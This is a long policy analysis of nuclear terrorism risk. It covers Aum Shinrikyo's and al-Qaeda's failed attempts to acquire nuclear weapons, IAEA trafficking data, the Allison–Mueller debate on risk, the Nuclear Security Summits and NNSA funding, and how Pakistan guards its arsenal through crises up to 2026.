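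RAND gives two reasons for the failure. Aum's leaders came to see how difficult it would be to obtain a nuclear weapon and put their money into chemical weapons instead, including sarin, the nerve agent that members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Russian officials also refused to supply what the cult wanted. Many Western analysts had assumed that such officials could be bribed. Their refusal is consistent with the discipline that kept Soviet warheads under guard after 1991, although a less conspicuous buyer might have succeeded. Asahara's timetable probably also discouraged a nuclear program, since he expected Armageddon in 1996 and the project might have taken a decade.

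### Al-Qaeda's purchases and its Pakistani visitors

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's founder, called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw the nuclear effort. According to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025), the group wanted these weapons both to use and to offset the West's military strength.

Al-Qaeda first tried to buy nuclear material in Sudan in the 1990s. Harmouch writes that it paid $1.5 million for uranium that tested as genuine in Cyprus. RAND describes the Sudanese purchases as a series of swindles involving radiological waste and "red mercury", a supposed nuclear ingredient that does not exist. Both accounts could be true, because the uranium could have been genuine but not highly enriched, which would make it of little use to a group that could not enrich it.

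The group became more ambitious in Afghanistan, where the Taliban protected it. Its in-house weapons researcher, Abu Khabab al-Masri, knew he lacked the necessary expertise. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, cites a memo in which he asked his superiors whether they could get help from "our Pakistani friends". They turned to Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a senior nuclear scientist who had recently retired. ExportControls.info (2002) reports that Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, who had both worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, had founded an organisation whose stated purpose was relief work and investment in Afghanistan. The two men met bin Laden there in August 2001, weeks before the September 11 attacks. Pakistan detained them for questioning in October, at the United States' request.

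The meeting does not seem to have brought al-Qaeda much closer to a nuclear weapon. RAND concluded from documents found in Kabul and elsewhere after the invasion that the group was very interested in nuclear weapons but had made little progress towards designing or making one. Mahmood and Majeed could offer advice and introductions but not fissile material. They were worrying because personnel screening of the American kind covers people who still have access to weapons and materials, whereas these two had retired and taken their knowledge and contacts with them.

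Al-Qaeda's leaders talked as if they had acquired nuclear weapons. One of them told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that anyone with $30 million could buy a "suitcase" nuclear weapon from a disgruntled Russian scientist. Al-Qaeda may have tried to buy one, but the public evidence suggests that it failed.

Analysts disagree about why al-Qaeda never obtained a nuclear weapon. RAND thinks that material was harder to find than al-Qaeda had expected, that building a weapon was very difficult and that Russian weapons were better guarded than their reputation suggested. Harmouch credits the United States and its allies, who broke up plots and killed or captured the specialists. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who thought American intelligence may have stopped al-Qaeda from acquiring a Pakistani weapon. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, the former CIA officer who compiled *Al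 Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, led the American investigation of al-Qaeda's programme after September 2001 and considered the programme methodical and professional.

Counterterrorism cannot be the main reason al-Qaeda failed before October 2001, because the group had several years of sanctuary in Afghanistan, with little military pressure, and still made almost no progress. It better explains the years since, when the group has been too busy surviving to run a large project. Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda might have acquired or built a device if it had kept its Afghan base. That is possible, but the little it had achieved by 2001 does not suggest that it was close.

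Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, also argues that the danger is returning. Al-Qaeda's de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, published a book in July 2023 that called weapons of mass destruction the only way to deter the group's enemies. A year later the UN reported up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan, and American commanders and intelligence officials admit that they see much less there than they used to. This is good evidence of intent and a safer base, but weaker evidence of nuclear capability, because most of the new technology Harmouch describes has nothing to do with fissile material, and she acknowledges that in practice al-Qaeda has preferred weapons that are easier to make.

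Other groups have come closer to reaching nuclear sites, or people with access to them, than to obtaining a weapon. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) recounts that people connected to the Islamic State secretly watched a senior Belgian nuclear industry official. When the Islamic State overran the Iraqi city of Mosul, it gained access to radioactive cobalt, which could have been used in a dirty bomb but not in a nuclear weapon.

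More recently, American officials have worried about "accelerationists", extremists who hope to speed up the collapse of society through violence. Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* describes the case of Ethan Melzer, who joined the US Army to further the aims of one such group. In 2020, shortly before his unit was due to go to a base in Turkey, he passed information about the unit to online contacts so that they could attack it. Reporters later identified the base as one that houses American nuclear weapons. In March 2023 he was sentenced to 45 years in prison. He had not tried to steal a weapon, but screening should catch insiders like him who were radicalised before they enlisted.

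### Thieves, swindlers and undercover police

Since neither group could make fissile material, both depended on finding somebody willing to sell or steal it. The best public evidence about that trade is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, in which member countries record nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. The database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 359 had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably had none, and in 1,120 the intent was unclear. Most of the lost and stolen items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material, which includes ordinary uranium.

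The most recent public count of incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium is older. The IAEA (2019) published these totals for 1993 to 2018:

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | All incidents | HEU | Plutonium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed or likely | 285 | 12 | 2 |
| Unclear | 965 | 3 | 1 |
| None, or unlikely | 2,247 | 18 | 1 |

These 37 cases make up about 1% of the total. They exclude smoke detectors and certain industrial instruments that contain plutonium, which the IAEA counts separately. Half of the 37 cases had no apparent criminal purpose, and some HEU turned up in shipments of scrap metal. More recent information, though incomplete, is also reassuring. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, only three of the incidents in 2024 were linked to trafficking or malicious use. None involved HEU or plutonium, and the authorities recovered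 all the material.

Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the last in 1994, when security in the former Soviet Union was at its worst. The typical trafficker is an amateur who hopes to make money and has no real plan, although in the past decade the IAEA has noted a few better-organised cases involving people who had trafficked material before.

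The figures have serious gaps. Countries report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything in 2025. The count rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. The database also includes scams that involved no radioactive material. Most importantly, it covers only the trade that officials discovered, and the IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded. In some of the cases in the 2019 fact sheet, there were signs that the seized material was a sample from a larger unsecured stock. A low count is therefore consistent with a small trade, but it cannot rule out the most serious possibility, a single large theft.

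In the late 1970s two fuel rods disappeared from a small research reactor in Kinshasa, in what was then Zaire. They held a little low-enriched uranium, which would have been extremely hard to use in a weapon. Both were still missing in the late 1990s, when a smuggling ring with links to Italian organised crime offered one for sale to undercover Italian police officers. RAND could not establish how the ring had obtained the rod, where the other one went or why the IAEA had not searched harder for them.

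Deception occurred at almost every stage. The smugglers wrongly believed that their rod was valuable as a weapon ingredient and that their customers were criminals. Al-Qaeda, as a buyer in Sudan, had made the mistake of trusting its suppliers. Buyers in this market can rarely tell whether material is genuine, and sellers cannot tell whether their customers are terrorists or police. The resulting mistrust is a useful barrier, and stings strengthen it. Stings also make the market harder to measure, because some of the demand investigators observe comes from other investigators.

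The Kinshasa case is weaker evidence of insider theft because the published accounts do not show who took the fuel rods, though an employee is an obvious suspect. The sabotage of Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear power plant in August 2014 is a clearer case of insider action. It caused expensive damage but no release of radiation. Investigators never identified the insider, even though they knew where and when the sabotage had happened and only a limited number of people had access. A thief who leaves no visible damage could be even harder to identify.

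### How likely is a terrorist bomb?

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not if policies did not change. Writing for NDU Press (2018), he recalled that George W. Bush and John Kerry had both named nuclear terrorism as the most serious threat to national security in their first presidential debate in 2004.

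Allison and his Harvard colleague Matthew Bunn worry about fissile material. Intelligence agencies had concluded by the 1980s that a capable group might well manage to build a crude bomb if it could get the material. The agencies were reassured by their belief that terrorists did not want to kill on that scale, because it would damage their cause. After Aum's attack in Tokyo and al-Qaeda's in September 2001, they could no longer rely on that belief. In Allison and Bunn's view, the main protection left is guarding the material, and that depends on the least careful country that has any.

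John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is wildly exaggerated. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he describes how people after the Cold War worried less about large arsenals and more about small ones, and then about tiny groups. They reasoned that terrorists who had brought down two skyscrapers with box cutters might soon advance to nuclear weapons. In his best-known argument, from *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he counts about twenty things that would all have to go right for a terrorist group to succeed. Even if each had a 50% chance, he calculates, the group's chance of success would be less than one in a million.

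Mueller multiplies correctly, since a half multiplied by itself twenty times is about one in 1,050,000. But the method works only if each figure is the chance of passing that step *given that the group has already passed all the earlier ones*. Consider a college where students must pass twenty courses to graduate and half of all students pass each course. If the results were independent, about one student in a million would graduate. Now suppose that half of the students are well prepared and pass any given course 95% of the time, while the other half pass 5% of the time. The pass rate in every course is still 50%. But a student who has passed the first two courses is almost certainly one of the well-prepared ones, and so has about a 95% chance of passing the third. The share of students who graduate is

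½ × 0.95²⁰ + ½ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. The pass rates are the same as before, and the answer is nearly 200,000 times larger.

A terrorist group that had got fissile material past its guards would resemble the well-prepared student, because it would probably have discipline, money and help from insiders, all of which would improve its later chances. But a larger team, though it has more skills, is also more likely to include an informer. The college example shows that "one in a million" depends almost entirely on Mueller's choice of a 50% chance of success for every step, however far the group has already come. It does not establish the actual risk, at 18% or any other number. Mueller's stronger argument is that a long project gives the police many opportunities and the group many reasons to give up, as Aum did.

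Allison's forecast has problems too. The decade it covered ended in 2014 without an attack or a publicly known near miss, which counts against it, though not decisively, since something with a 60% chance of happening fails to happen 40% of the time. The forecast was also conditional on policies that governments then changed, which makes it almost impossible to refute. Mueller's complaint about exaggeration also has some basis. Laura Holgate, who led American preparations for the Nuclear Security Summits, wrote in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2026) that the blast and radiation from a single weapon could kill hundreds of millions of people. That figure is many times the population of any city.

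The histories of Aum and al-Qaeda support one of Allison and Bunn's claims, that material is the main obstacle, because neither group overcame it. They therefore provide very little evidence of how hard the remaining steps would have been. Libya's experience suggests that practical skill is scarcer than documents, but Libya was trying to produce its own material, which a group that stole material would not have to do.

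The National Academies committee, which had access to classified information, took a position between the two camps. It judged the probability of nuclear terrorism to be low and did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon or an improvised device, but it thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing. Even a low probability justifies substantial spending when an attack could destroy the centre of a city. The committee also credited existing security programmes with helping to keep the probability low, so the absence of an attack is not in itself a reason to stop funding them.

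### Would a state hand one over?

A group would not need to obtain nuclear material itself if a government gave it a weapon. The fear that Saddam Hussein might do so was one of the arguments for invading Iraq in 2003. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) tested the assumption behind this fear, that a government could strike through terrorists and stay anonymous.

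Lieber and Press looked at how often investigators had identified the groups behind past terrorist attacks. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* gives a rate of 73% for attacks with high casualties and 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press argue that identifying a group's sponsor should then be easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would expect the same devastating retaliation for giving terrorists a weapon as for launching it.

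Lieber and Press argue convincingly that a leader who wants to survive would not deliberately give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Their data come from ordinary attacks, and a nuclear explosion would set off a much larger investigation, so the chance of being caught is probably higher than in their data. But deterrence depends on the chance the leader perceives, and Lieber and Press acknowledge that their conclusion depends on leaders understanding the facts. Their short list of suspects is also out of date. Iran, which supports Hamas and Hezbollah, has built up a large stock of highly enriched uranium since they wrote, and the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017.

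A more important limit is that the theory covers only deliberate transfers by states. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes this point in its title. The National Academies committee lists three ways a terrorist group could get what it needs: a state helps it, a state's controls fail, or the state itself fails. The threat of retaliation discourages the first but does little to prevent the other two, because governments do not choose them.

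Robert Litwak, in the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, treats negligence as something policy towards states can also influence, since every route to a terrorist bomb begins with something a state did or failed to do. Governments could be told that they will be held responsible for material stolen from them. But a government that expects punishment for a theft has a reason to hide it, just when other countries most need a warning.

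Governments often arm groups that they do not fully control. In June 2023, for example, Russia briefly lost control of the Wagner Group, a mercenary force it had trained and sponsored. The National Academies committee still expects the risk of discovery to deter most governments from giving such groups nuclear weapons. The groups themselves are harder to deter because, although many have leaders who want to survive, a few, like Aum, would welcome retaliation.

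### The summits and the loss of momentum

If theft is the more likely danger, the remedy is to guard fissile material better and keep it in fewer places. The Nunn-Lugar program began this work in the former Soviet Union. President Barack Obama tried to extend it worldwide through four Nuclear Security Summits, held in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016).

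The summits' organisers believed that experts already knew how to protect nuclear material but that governments lacked the will to pay for it. They therefore invited heads of government rather than technical officials, and kept the summits outside the UN to avoid its slow negotiations. The roughly 50 countries they chose held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. They expected each leader to bring a pledge, known as a "house gift", such as giving up a stock of uranium or tightening security at a site. American embassies had often spent months encouraging these pledges. Holgate counts 935 national commitments over the four summits.

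Some of the results are permanent. Fifteen countries got rid of their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material, according to *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase 2026). The summits also brought in enough ratifications for an amended convention on physical protection, the only treaty that requires countries to protect their nuclear materials and facilities, to take effect in May 2016. Over a longer period, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 30 countries and Taiwan have given up all their civilian highly enriched uranium, and at least 94 research reactors that used it as fuel have closed or switched to another kind. Later governments cannot easily reverse these changes, and sites that no longer hold any material do not depend on guards to keep it secure.

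Progress slowed sharply once the leaders stopped meeting. Only two countries have given up their weapons-usable material since 2016. A group of senior officials that was supposed to keep up the pressure went dormant during the pandemic. At the IAEA's nuclear security conference in 2024, governments failed for the first time to agree on a joint declaration, although more than 70 countries backed a statement by the conference's presidents.

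Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, calls the present state of nuclear security "a phase of regression". She attributes it partly to earlier success, as the easier removals of nuclear material are finished and other dangers now dominate the news. She also blames an old division between richer and poorer countries. Many governments without nuclear weapons regard nuclear security as a favour they do for the West, and think disarmament by the nuclear powers would be a better solution. Neakrase adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has deepened the divisions within the IAEA.

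Roecker goes further and writes that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest in decades. He cites an index from NTI, where he works, in which the countries with the most to protect, including the 22 that hold weapons-usable material, scored lower overall for the first time. Their scores fell because of growing stocks of separated plutonium, less openness towards other countries and more political violence. Protection against insiders had stopped improving. Neakrase also works for NTI and Holgate used to, so these warnings are less independent than they look. The index measures conditions that affect how easy theft is, not thefts themselves, and the IAEA's data show no rise in trafficking of HEU or plutonium. But the plutonium stocks and failed conferences are matters of record and do not depend on NTI's judgement.

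There are a few signs that governments are still working on nuclear security. Parties to the physical protection convention agreed on a common document in 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and will meet again in 2027. In March 2024, more than 50 countries sent people to a symposium on insider threats.

The United States has paid for much of this work but is now shifting its budget away from it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, also runs programmes to secure material abroad. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from two Congressional Research Service reports, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* and *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

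| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing weapons-usable material from civilian use | 464 | 496 | 328 | 266 |
| Securing material abroad and detecting smuggling | 533 | 524 | 525 | 391 |
| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 470 | 503 | 531 | 686 |

The request for 2027 would cut the removal programme by 19% from the year before and the security programme by 26%, while counterterrorism and emergency response would gain 29%. Spending on the American stockpile would rise by 35%, to $27.4 billion. The NNSA says the security programme needs less because Congress gave it more than it requested in 2026 and it has not finished spending the extra money. That money may cover the security programme's cut for a year, but it does not explain why the removal programme would get little more than half of its 2024 budget. The removal programme also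 pays for some domestic work, such as managing surplus American plutonium, so the table does not show exactly how much less would be available for removals abroad.

By mid-July 2026 the armed services committees of both houses had approved the total the NNSA requested for nonproliferation, although senators at an appropriations hearing had asked about the cuts to its budget and staff. The agency's head, Williams (2026), told a House committee in April that reducing stocks of weapons-usable material abroad "directly reinforces deterrence" and that these capabilities "must be strengthened". His budget would instead put more money into finding and responding to a device, which could happen only after the material for it had gone missing.

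## Pakistan: guarding an arsenal amid militancy and crisis

Pakistan has to protect its nuclear weapons from both militants at home and India, a larger neighbour with stronger conventional forces. Some measures that help against one threat increase the danger from the other. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the arsenal at about 170 warheads, which might reach 200 by the late 2020s. The arsenal has grown more slowly than outsiders expected. Kristensen, Korda and Johns (2023) gave the same total in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2023* and thought it could reach 200 by 2025.

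### A civilian chair and a military secretariat

The National Command Authority decides how Pakistan develops its nuclear weapons and whether to use them. General Pervez Musharraf, then the country's military ruler, announced it in February 2000, and parliament gave it a legal basis in 2010. The prime minister chaired it under that law, and four other ministers and the most senior military commanders sat on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a launch needed consensus among the members, with the chair casting the final vote.

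The authority's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), does most of the work. An army general runs it, and its officers handle war plans, weapon development, storage, budgets and arms control. Feroz Hassan Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, writes that no other nuclear state has a body like it. (The author is a former Pakistani brigadier, not the A. Q. Khan who sold centrifuges.)

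Judging by Feroz Khan's history, civilian control of Pakistan's nuclear programme is much weaker in practice than in law. The military has directed the programme since it overthrew Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in 1977. The 2010 law lets the prime minister delegate powers to senior officers, and parliament avoids debating the subject. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in 2013 to reform the system but did not do so after winning the election. Feroz Khan finds it hard to believe that Sharif had complete command of sensitive nuclear matters.

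### Screening, separate storage and codes

A. Q. Khan's sales and the retired scientists' meeting with Osama bin Laden showed that Pakistan's insiders were a danger even after they left their jobs. The 2010 law therefore covers retired as well as serving personnel. It sets prison terms of up to 25 years for leaking secrets and lets SPD investigate suspicious conduct. At a workshop in 2007, Pakistani officials said they had tightened security clearances but still needed to do more to control nuclear expertise.

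Pakistan reportedly keeps its nuclear weapons in parts in peacetime. A 2001 US Defense Department report judged this probable, and Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist closely involved in the programme, said that no weapon is "available in assembled form" unless Pakistan needs to launch it. Separating the parts guards against an accidental launch and the theft of a complete weapon, but it also creates more places to guard and more people with access to them.

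Former officers say that Pakistan has developed its own coded locks (permissive action links). Feroz Khan writes only that warheads "likely" have codes, and he doubts that Pakistan's control technology matches what the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War.

| Safeguard | Evidence | What outsiders do not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command authority under the prime minister | Confirmed by law | How much say the prime minister would have in a war |
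| Penalties for serving and retired insiders | Confirmed by law | How well screening finds disloyal staff |
| Parts stored separately | American estimate and a Pakistani scientist's statement | Whether this applies to newer weapons |
| Two or three people to authenticate launch codes | Claimed by current and former officials | Whether this would hold in a crisis |
| Coded locks | Claimed by former officers | Which weapons have them, and how good they are |
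| Central control throughout a war | Claimed by officials | What orders commanders have if they lose contact |

The United States reportedly offered help with nuclear security soon after September 2001. Pakistan accepted advice, training and some basic equipment but has refused to let Americans into its weapons facilities. Its leaders had reason to be wary. In 2001 they were unsure whether the United States would attack the arsenal if Pakistan refused to help against the Taliban, and the American raid that killed bin Laden in 2011 started a public debate about whether foreign forces could destroy the weapons. Pakistan therefore guards its nuclear secrets against other governments as well as militants, which also prevents friendly governments from checking its assurances. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2008 that he believed the weapons were secure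 but that "there are limits to what I know".

### Attacks on military bases

Militants have forced their way into well-defended bases several times. In October 2009 gunmen attacked the army's headquarters and took hostages. In May 2011 a small team fought for hours inside a naval air base in Karachi and destroyed two patrol aircraft. In September 2014 al-Qaeda's South Asian branch tried to seize a navy frigate with the help of naval personnel, and a naval court later sentenced five officers to death.

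These attacks show that militants can get past a base's outer defences, sometimes with help from inside. There is no public evidence that any of the attackers sought a nuclear weapon or came close to one. They wanted to kill people and destroy or capture conventional equipment, which they could do in a few hours. Nuclear thieves would need to find what they wanted, carry it off and keep it, and they would face a separate guard force. The Congressional Research Service puts that force at 10,000, while an SPD official counted more than 25,000 people in the division's security and intelligence branches.

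The frigate case is the most worrying of the three, because the plot depended on people the navy had already screened. Vetting has also failed outside the armed forces. In January 2011 a guard protecting Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab province, shot him dead. The guard had no connection to nuclear weapons, but the killing raised doubts about how well Pakistan checks the people it arms.

### Readiness against security

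Pakistan's nuclear weapons are easiest to protect from thieves in guarded storage sites, but India could attack those sites. Moving and hiding the weapons makes them more likely to survive an Indian strike but easier to steal, damage or fire without authorization. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argued that weapons on the move are "inherently less secure" and more exposed to insiders.

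Feroz Khan describes three choices the command authority would have as war approached. It could leave the weapons in storage, which would keep the situation stable but weaken deterrence. It could send out the parts for crews to assemble on orders, but India might attack before the crews finished. Or it could send out complete weapons and give field commanders standing instructions for a breakdown in communications, an arrangement he calls partial pre-delegation. He thinks Pakistan would probably lean towards the third choice, because with an Indian army advancing, ensuring that the weapons always worked would matter more than preventing every misuse. Pakistani officials insist that they would keep central control in all circumstances.

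Under Arceneaux's theory, Pakistan's stronger neighbour and independent army favour early delegation, while the threats it faces at home favour central control.

Short-range weapons make the choice harder. After a ten-month standoff in 2001–02, India developed plans, informally known as Cold Start, for a quick, limited invasion that would not provoke a nuclear response. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres that it first tested in 2011. General Khalid Kidwai, a former head of SPD, said such weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations by the other side". But a missile with such a short range has to be close to the fighting, where its crew might lose contact with headquarters or fire early for fear that India was about to destroy it. In 2016 Rose Gottemoeller, a senior American arms control official, told senators that she was confident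 about the arsenal's general security, but that battlefield weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed.

Pakistan has also been preparing to put nuclear weapons at sea. In 2017 it tested a cruise missile from an underwater platform. As of 2019, according to Feroz Khan, the navy had not decided whether its submarines would patrol continuously or wait in port. A submarine on patrol may lose contact with its commanders, and its crew could not retaliate if they had to wait for missing weapon parts. If Pakistan's navy resists locks on its weapons because it fears losing contact, as the US Navy long did, it will depend more heavily on the crew's loyalty.

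### A stray missile from India

India was responsible for the only publicly known accidental missile launch between the two countries, although most discussion of nuclear custody in South Asia concerns Pakistan. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian BrahMos, a conventional cruise missile, flew into Pakistan and crashed in Punjab without killing anyone. Pakistan's military reported it the next day, and India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

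Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. Pakistan did not retaliate. Restraint was fairly easy because a single missile had landed harmlessly, the two countries were not in a crisis, and a ceasefire in Kashmir was holding. India has since used BrahMos missiles to attack Pakistan. In another crisis, Pakistani officers would have far less reason to assume that a stray one was a mistake.

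### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, though it released little evidence, and suspended a treaty on sharing river water. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting that followed. It is an early account, and Clary expected later evidence to correct it.

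| Date | India | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 May | Struck nine sites that it linked to militants, avoiding military targets | Apparently shot down up to four Indian aircraft |
| 8–9 May | Attacked air defences with drones | Apparently sent waves of drones, but denied it |
| Night of 9–10 May | Hit air bases and other military sites across Pakistan | Fired conventional ballistic missiles and larger drones, with little visible effect |
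| 10 May | Agreed to a ceasefire | Sought and agreed to a ceasefire |

Fewer than 200 people died, but the fighting went further than any between the two countries in decades. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan used conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India.

The clearest nuclear signal came on the morning of 10 May, when Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. In the February 2019 crisis, the authority did meet, and the military's spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Clary judges that there was less open nuclear signalling in 2025 than in many earlier crises. He found very little evidence for a rumour that India had struck a nuclear storage site,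 and the Indian air force denied the strike.

American behaviour suggests that more may have been happening than the public saw. On 8 May Vice President J.D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what CNN called "alarming intelligence", he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. By CNN's chronology, he called before the heaviest strikes and before Pakistan mentioned the command authority. Clary suggests that the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles, or possibly a change in its nuclear readiness, but nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was.

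Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and to India's foreign minister. That afternoon the two countries' directors of military operations used an existing hotline to agree to stop firing. India says the agreement was purely bilateral, while Clary attributes a major role to the United States.

Both governments limited what they attacked, but they did not always understand each other. Because Pakistan denied its first drone attack, the Pakistani public saw India's reply as new aggression. By the last night, Clary writes, neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was". Both chose to stop, although either could have found a reason to continue.

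### Confidence in the generals and fear of the next crisis

*A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) makes the strongest case for confidence. It examines five crises between 2001 and 2025 and finds no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. It argues that most apparent nuclear signalling was meant to bring in the United States as a mediator. India and Pakistan both must take several steps before using a nuclear weapon, which gives diplomats time to intervene. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British research group BASIC, points to a shared fear of nuclear war, which gives each side some confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and escalation.

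Pakistan's officers also have strong motives to keep control of the arsenal. It is their main protection against India, and a head of French foreign intelligence argued in 2010 that Pakistan's leaders knew their international standing depended on controlling it completely.

Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so he is defending a system he helped to run. The five crises also leave out the 1999 Kargil conflict, during which, according to former Clinton administration officials, Pakistan's military began preparing missiles to carry nuclear weapons. The command authority did not exist then, and Pakistan may have become more cautious since. But outsiders learned of the preparations only because American officials disclosed them, so the lack of public evidence of such preparations in later crises is only moderately reassuring.

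Pessimists worry mainly about the next crisis. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) describes May 2025 as a significant expansion of conventional fighting below the nuclear threshold. India's responses to terrorist attacks grew in intensity and scope from 2016 to 2019 and again in 2025, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* reported that after the ceasefire Modi promised "precise and decisive strikes" on terrorist havens.

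Yusuf and Zeb share much of this worry. They fear that either country may start keeping nuclear weapons deployed, that one may use conventional weapons to attack the other's nuclear forces, and that Pakistan may stop trusting the United States to mediate. They disagree with the pessimists mostly about how reassuring the past is.

The fighting in May 2025 is good evidence that Indian and Pakistani leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war. It provides little information about how well Pakistan could guard weapons in the field, because there is no public evidence that any left storage. The view that Pakistan's weapons are secure is therefore better supported for peacetime than for a long war, when the army would have to disperse them while under attack.

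### One chain of command

Since the fighting, Pakistan has put more of its nuclear command under the army chief. The 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, to whom SPD had answered. It also created a chief of defence forces, who is also the army chief, and a separate commander of the National Strategic Command. Munir became the first chief of defence forces in December. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that the post gives him full command of SPD.

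The prime minister appoints the strategic commander on the army chief's recommendation. The commander must be an army general and serves a three-year term, renewable for three more. No court can review the appointment. General Aamer Raza got the job in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, says that the commander reports through the army's chain of command and that the amendment gave five-star officers lifelong immunity from prosecution. Munir is the only five-star officer.

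On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed a law on the defence forces and amendments to the 2010 command authority act, while the opposition boycotted the vote and walked out (The Express Tribune, *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026*, 2026). The Senate passed both bills the same day (News Makers, *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026*, 2026). According to Rickenstorf's *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan's New Defence Laws* (2026), the laws further increased Munir's authority over the strategic command.

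The army is also expanding its conventional missile forces under a new Army Rocket Force Command. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) interprets this as a sign that nuclear weapons are no longer at the centre of Pakistan's strategy. If Pakistan can answer an Indian attack with conventional missiles, it has less reason to move nuclear ones towards the front. But India might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one.

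Krepon thought the army's unity was essential to nuclear security and feared that a long struggle between the president, prime minister and army chief would damage that unity. A single chain of command may reduce this risk. With Munir in charge of both the army and the nuclear forces, rival commanders are less likely to issue conflicting orders. But the arrangement depends heavily on his judgement and leaves fewer senior people outside his chain of command who could object to a bad order.

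## Iran: inspections, air strikes and uranium that cannot be verified

Governments that want nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to make them, go about it in different ways. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) sorts them by strategy. Besides hedging, in which a government puts off the decision to build a weapon, he describes hiding and sprinting. A government that is hiding has decided to build a weapon and tries to finish before anybody finds out. One that is sprinting builds as fast as it can without much concealment, which is realistic only for a country that others dare not attack, such as the Soviet Union in the 1940s. (Narang also describes states that build a bomb under a powerful patron's protection, as Pakistan did while the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.)

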